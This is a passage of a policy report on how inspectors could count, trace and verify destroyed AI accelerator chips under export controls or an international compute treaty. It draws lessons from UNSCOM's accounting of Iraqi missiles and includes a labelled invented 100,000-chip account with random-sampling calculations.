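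Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not said when the new requirement would start, which generations of chips it covered or what would happen to a company that refused. It is also unclear how much Nvidia can see. TecnoAndroid describes software on the customer's servers that sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, while *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) reports that the system does not automatically send Nvidia the chips' locations.

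Export licences are another possible source for an inventory, but they record permission to sell, not delivery. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but none had shipped as of that month. Counting the licences as deliveries would have overstated China's stock by hundreds of thousands of chips.

Licences also cover only some of the world's buyers. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (March 2026) described a draft rule that would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, giving the US government a record of nearly every foreign sale. According to Fudan University, the government withdrew the draft before issuing it.

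### Smuggling cases and what their figures count

Published figures on chip smuggling differ widely, partly because they measure different things. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, it traced $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips through regional trade routes and linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company. American prosecutors have charged people linked to the server maker Super Micro with organising shipments of Nvidia-equipped servers to China. The US Senate sponsor of a bill to reward whistleblowers cited reports of at least eight large smuggling networks, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

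| Case | Quantity | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS's traced shipments | $13.4 million | Three types of Nvidia chip |
| Megaspeed | $4.6 billion | Purchases linked to the company, with no finding that all of them went to China |
| Servers linked to Super Micro | about $2.5 billion | Servers that prosecutors say the accused sent to China |
| Eight networks | over $100 million each | Transactions described in reports |
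| Huawei's front companies | more than 2 million chips | Chips allegedly ordered from TSMC |

Only the last figure is a number of chips, and the dollar amounts can be converted only roughly. If a server with eight accelerators costs $300,000 to $400,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 to 67,000 accelerators. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 accelerators. An inventory that missed 50,000 would have a serious gap even if, as Nvidia has said, the diversion found so far is insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

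The Megaspeed case shows why an inspector should ask for identifiers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of the company, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, but the Commerce Department put it on its list of restricted companies on 23 November. Nvidia's count may well be correct, but if Nvidia only counted the chips, Megaspeed could in principle have passed with borrowed or broken boards. Nvidia could make its claim much stronger by showing that the identifiers matched those of the chips it had sold.

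### Chips sold before any register

A register that starts in 2027 will miss chips sold earlier unless somebody adds them. Chip makers could reconstruct those deliveries if they have kept the files. The Soviet Union began selling Scuds to Iraq in 1974, long before anybody planned to inspect them, and its records were still good enough for UNSCOM in the 1990s. Governments that may want an inventory should therefore require chip makers to keep their files now.

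It would be harder to find out who has the older chips today. Many have had several owners, and some of those owners may have kept poor records or gone out of business. Fleet Intelligence's attestation also doesn't cover the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, though the prototypes suggest that makers could add some location checks through software. For still older chips, inspectors might have to rely on board labels and the identifiers that ordinary software can read.

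Under Huizenga's text, the security requirement would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it within or between foreign countries, so a chip already abroad that never changes hands might escape it. But the department's power to verify locations and keep records also covers chips that companies have already exported. The department could therefore ask where those chips are, even if it could not require all of them to transmit their locations automatically.

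Inspectors would have to account for every chip that is on the makers' lists but that no owner has declared, much like the six serial numbers missing from Iraq's diaries. There would be many such chips in the register's first years, and a state could hide a useful amount of computing power among them. They would matter less over time if makers kept selling faster chips in larger numbers.

### Makers outside the register

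UNSCOM could count the Scuds Iraq imported far better than the missiles it tried to build, and imported chips would likewise be easier to count than domestic ones. If Huawei designs an accelerator and a Chinese foundry makes it, Nvidia and TSMC have no record of it. China's government might order its companies to show inspectors their records, but the inspected state would control both the seller's records and the buyer's.

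Google's own chips raise a milder version of the problem. A company that designs accelerators and keeps them makes no sale, so there is no seller's record to compare with its own. If an outside foundry made the chips, it can still report how many. Inspectors would need foundry figures for American companies too, because the Huizenga text exempts all chips inside the United States. A register built on it would help enforce export controls, but would leave a large part of the world's accelerators out of any international account.

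If a chip maker won't cooperate, inspectors could try to count a scarce part that it has to import, as UNSCOM did with Iraq's turbo pumps. High-speed memory is a good candidate because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of it. If inspectors knew how much of this memory a country had imported and how much each accelerator needed, they could calculate the largest number of accelerators the country could have built.

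The same calculation works with dies. If Huawei obtained 2 million from TSMC and used two in each accelerator, it could have built at most a million accelerators from them, and fewer if some were faulty. The limit holds only while the country cannot make the part itself or buy it secretly. Once Chinese companies can make enough dies and memory of their own, inspectors will no longer be able to calculate a maximum from import records and will have to look at the factories.

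## Accounting for retired and destroyed accelerators: a worked example

A register of AI accelerators starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, because chips break, change hands and go to scrap. Inspectors can query a chip that still runs, but they have to rely on records and remnants for one that no longer responds, as UNSCOM did for the 85 missiles that Iraq blew up in secret.

### Failures, repairs and resales

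An accelerator can fail, go back to its maker for repair or replacement, go to a new owner, or be scrapped. Only scrapping should remove it from an international account, because a sold chip still exists and a failed chip may work again after a restart.

This makes the published failure rates hard to compare. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 processors at an American supercomputing centre. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, extrapolated from Meta's training run for Llama 3. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) covers a training job on about 32,000 processors.

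| Published rate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.45% a year | Processors that technicians physically replaced |
| About 9% a year | Processor and memory faults that disrupted Meta's run |
| 2–5% a month | IBM's hardware failures, many needing repair by the vendor |
| 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | Interruptions of a training job, 78% of them due to hardware |

Many interruptions do no lasting damage. *Leto* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, resolved 22.7 per cent of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. In a smaller study of 256 processors, restarting resolved 73 per cent of failures. An inspector who mistook every interruption in the last line for a dead server would expect an owner to lose 84 per cent of its servers in a year.

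Counting logged errors overstates losses even more. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) counted 63,253 errors on one supercomputer, but a single processor produced nearly all of the most common type. One kind of serious memory fault affected only six of the 848 processors and another only four, and staff probably replaced those.

The replacement rate of 0.45 per cent is therefore the most useful figure for an inventory, although it comes from one fairly small site. At that rate, the owners of a million accelerators would replace 4,500 a year. If every fault in Shilov's estimate meant a dead chip, they would lose 90,000. With a gap that wide, inspectors could not tell from the published rates whether an owner who reported 20,000 broken chips was honest or was hiding most of them.

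### How long a chip stays useful

Estimates of service life also vary widely. Shilov quotes an unnamed Google architect who expected data-centre processors to last only one to three years. Fortune (2026) reports an argument that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years, based on figures in which an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

Some of these estimates include chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, explains that a data centre with a limited power supply may replace a working chip because a newer one earns several times as much from the same electricity. The old chip can then move from training new models to running existing ones, and later to general scientific computing.

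There is good evidence that many chips last much longer than three years. Goedecke, a blogger, notes that Google has claimed to run eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020. *On GPU Depreciation*, an ornncompute newsletter about the market for computing power, quotes retirement dates from Microsoft's cloud service that imply seven to nine years of use for several older Nvidia processors. The companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, but they would struggle to rent out servers that didn't work.

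Even after a cloud company retires a chip, somebody else may use it. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe building a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s entirely from second-hand parts and running it for a year. The cluster could run a language model with 70 billion parameters. A V100 cost $10,000 when it came out in 2018 and about $60 in March 2026. As chips get cheaper, sellers have less reason to keep receipts, so inspectors may lose track of the chips well before they stop working.

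The problem will grow. Disposal companies expect a new generation of AI servers to near the end of their service lives later this decade (Snowden, 2026, *AI servers reshape ITAD sector, recyclers brace for new wave*).

### What remains of a destroyed chip

Data centres don't necessarily destroy the hardware they retire. Google takes its old servers apart, and in 2024 it recovered about 8.8 million components for reuse or resale. Owners are stricter about storage drives because these hold data. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory shredded more than 32,000 of them and recycled the metal. Accelerators normally lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off, so owners have less reason to shred them.

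There seems to be no published test of whether inspectors could identify a shredded accelerator. They could not use attestation, because it requires a working chip. They would need a legible label from the board or a marking on the outside of the chip. Coarse shredding might leave some of these intact, but fine shredding would leave few. Melting would destroy them all, as it did with most of Iraq's turbo pumps.

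This puts inspectors in roughly the position UNSCOM was in with the Scud engines, since somebody could have faked the serial number on a fragment. American prosecutors in the Super Micro smuggling case say the accused set up non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already in China. Avellar recommends using serial numbers for screening and attestation of a running chip for confirmation, but wrecked chips can't run, so inspectors can only screen them.

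Inspectors can avoid the difficulty by querying each chip just before they watch it being destroyed. If the chip has already failed, they have to rely on its label and a close examination. An owner could then try to pass off a broken chip as a different, working chip that he means to keep.

### What a certificate proves

Companies that dispose of hardware often give the owner a certificate. The usual American guide, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers ways to make it infeasible to access the data on a device. According to Blancco, which sells erasure software, the certificate should give the device's maker, model and serial number, and the method used, which may be "clear", "purge" or "destroy".

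An inspector has to read the last item carefully, since someone can clear a drive and reuse it the same day. Even a certificate of destruction proves only that someone signed a statement about a serial number. It is stronger evidence if the signer is independent of the owner, saw the device destroyed and checked that the label belonged to it.

Proper disposal can fail even when the owner has strong reasons to want it. Compute Law Blog puts the cost of one such failure to Morgan Stanley, the American bank, at $155 million in fines and settlements. A state that wanted to keep its chips would not share the bank's motive to dispose of them properly.

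The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is stricter. It would count a broken or surplus chip as working until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction by a method the body had approved. Owners could not salvage or sell parts without permission. Governments might also buy up broken chips cheaply so that nobody could repair them for secret use.

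This would have spared UNSCOM much of its trouble, because it leaves the owner nothing to gain from secret destruction. If he destroys 1,000 chips on his own, they stay on the books. But inspectors would have to guard the destruction site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that a state might divert chips from it.

### An invented account of 100,000 chips

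The following case is invented. According to the makers' records, a state has acquired 100,000 accelerators, each with a serial number. It gives inspectors this account:

| What became of the chips | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Still held | 88,000 | Every chip answers an attestation request |
| Sold | 6,000 | The buyers' receipts match |
| Destroyed under supervision | 4,000 | Inspectors present |
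| Declared as destroyed without witnesses | 2,000 | The owner's statement |
| Total | 100,000 | |

The account balances, but the only evidence for the last 2,000 is the state's own statement. The inspectors therefore collect the debris. They read 1,950 serial numbers and match them to the list, which leaves a residual of 50.

This is 0.05 per cent of the whole stock but 2.5 per cent of the chips that the state says it destroyed on its own. UNSCOM did about as well with the secretly destroyed Scuds, for which it was missing two of 85 engines, or 2.4 per cent.

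The 50 chips may well be in the debris, with illegible markings. The inspectors should first look for damaged or miscopied numbers that almost match those of the missing chips. They can then count the processors in the debris without identifying them. If they find the remains of about 2,000, the missing 50 are probably among them. If they find only 1,950, the state has more to explain. This works only if the pieces are large enough to count, which is a good reason to forbid fine shredding before anyone has examined the chips.

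The 6,000 sold chips may deserve more attention than the residual of 50. Matching receipts show that the seller's and buyer's records agree, but the buyer could be a front company. If the receipts for 2 per cent of the sold chips were false, 120 chips would be missing, more than twice the residual. The inspectors should ask the buyers to have these chips respond to attestation requests too, because somebody still has to verify a chip after it moves to the buyer's account.

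So the residual depends on what evidence the inspectors accept, as it did for the Scuds. If they counted sold chips as accounted for only after querying them, the residual would start at 6,050.

### Checking a random sample

Reading 2,000 damaged labels is slow work, and the inspectors may prefer to start with a sample. Suppose the state has stored the debris so that it can find the remains of any given chip. The inspectors choose 120 of the 2,000 serial numbers at random and ask to see those remains. If 50 chips are missing, any one choice has a 97.5 per cent chance of falling on a chip whose remains exist. The chance that all 120 do is 0.975 multiplied by itself 120 times, so the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is

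1 − 0.975¹²⁰ ≈ 0.95

The inspectors thus have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that something is missing after checking only 6 per cent of the debris. The true chance is slightly higher, nearly 96 per cent, because they would not choose the same number twice. On average, they would select three of the missing chips.

With the same sample, they would have about a 70 per cent chance of noticing 20 missing chips and a 26 per cent chance of noticing five. If they drew the 120 numbers from all 100,000 chips instead of the doubtful 2,000, their chance of hitting one of the 50 would fall to about 6 per cent, and they would need nearly 6,000 numbers to get back to 95 per cent. It is therefore better to sample each line of the account separately and to check most thoroughly the lines with the weakest evidence.

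The calculation assumes the state can't predict the inspectors' choice and can't fake what they ask for. If it could produce convincing fakes for half the missing chips, the chance of catching it would drop from 95 to 78 per cent.

Avellar proposes a similar check for chips in use. The US Commerce Department would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had sent a chip to another country would struggle to bring it back in time. The department could lend a replacement during the check. Honest owners would face little disruption, since data centres swap out faulty chips anyway.

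*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough to catch diversion, because a data centre that can train a leading model needs so many chips. This is right if one owner hides a few thousand chips out of 100,000, but less convincing if a hundred owners each lose a few dozen, because each loss would look like ordinary carelessness.

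### When a residual matters

The two missing Scuds were 0.24 per cent of the 819. The same share of a million accelerators is about 2,400. Whether that is a lot depends on how much computing power a treaty's drafters consider dangerous.

The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any unmonitored group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It estimates that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the training limit. Working together at the same efficiency, 2,400 would need about five days. In two weeks they could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which the draft describes as near the state of the art in August 2025.

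Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the thresholds of four proposals, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column scales up the draft treaty's estimate.

| Proposal | Operations above which it bans training | Time for 2,400 H100s |
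|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²⁴ | 5 days |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | 7 weeks |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 13 years |

The same residual would undermine the first agreement but hardly threaten a ban at 10²⁷. The two proposals in the last line also regulate the speed of a computing cluster, however. Both would require a licence for 2,400 H100s, which can perform roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, though neither would ban them outright. Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds to fall as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, so a tolerable residual could become dangerous even if nobody hid another chip. Newer chips are also faster than the H100, so fewer of them would do the same work.

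Even the 50 chips in the invented case matter under the draft treaty's standard. If they are H100s, they are three times the size of the permitted group and could reach the training limit in about eight months.

Inspectors would have trouble finding 2,400 hidden chips by looking for the building that housed them. It would draw about 2.4 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2. Four sites are a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, if a count leaves thousands of chips unexplained, inspectors can't rely much on satellites to show that the chips are harmless.

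Random checks could easily reveal a gap of this size. If inspectors checked about 1,250 serial numbers drawn at random from the million, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 2,400. Interpreting the result would be harder. Even at the lowest published failure rate, owners would replace 4,500 broken chips a year, and poor paperwork for half of those would leave a gap almost as large.

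Inspectors should therefore look at how the missing chips are distributed. If 2,400 chips of many models are missing from hundreds of owners over several years, bad record-keeping is the likely explanation. If they all came from one shipment to one company, they could be running together somewhere. UNSCOM could not learn much this way from two missiles, but thousands of chips might show a pattern.

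Nobody is close to this accuracy today. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. That is 5 per cent of the total, about twenty times the share of Scuds that UNSCOM could not account for.

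### Where the comparison fails

Iraq had used up most of its Scuds before the inspectors arrived, many of them in launches that outsiders could see. Once Iraq had fired a missile, inspectors could close its entry for good. A chip can run for years without being used up, and outsiders see nothing comparable to a launch. Most entries in a chip account therefore stay open, and inspectors have to keep checking them. The draft treaty would require a new register every 90 days.

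On the other hand, inspectors can identify a working chip by querying it, which was not possible with a Scud. In the invented case, they identify 88 per cent of the chips this way. Unlike UNSCOM, a chip inspector would have the best evidence for the largest part of the stock, provided that the owner allows the queries.

The number of chips gives their owner an advantage over inspectors. UNSCOM could discuss a single missile with Iraq for months, but inspectors could not do that for each of 2,400 chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that manufacturers produce millions of these chips a year, and that the chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. Finding an Al Hussein would have proved a violation because Iraq had no civilian reason to own one, but an accelerator found in a warehouse might be a spare.

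A count of known chips also leaves out any that never got onto the list. Avellar notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It had relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities. Chip inspectors who only checked declared serial numbers could make the same mistake.

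Finally, a capable attacker might defeat attestation by extracting a chip's secret key or tampering with the systems that check the replies. The draft treaty warns that the security of current chips would probably not withstand a determined state. While a forged diary entry could hide one missile, a flaw in attestation might affect every chip of the same design. In the invented case, that could undermine the evidence for all 88,000 chips at once.

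Inspectors should therefore examine some of those chips by hand. If 2,200 of the 88,000 replies were false, a random sample of 120 chips would have the same 95 per cent chance of including at least one with a false reply. If only 50 were false, the sample would almost certainly miss them.
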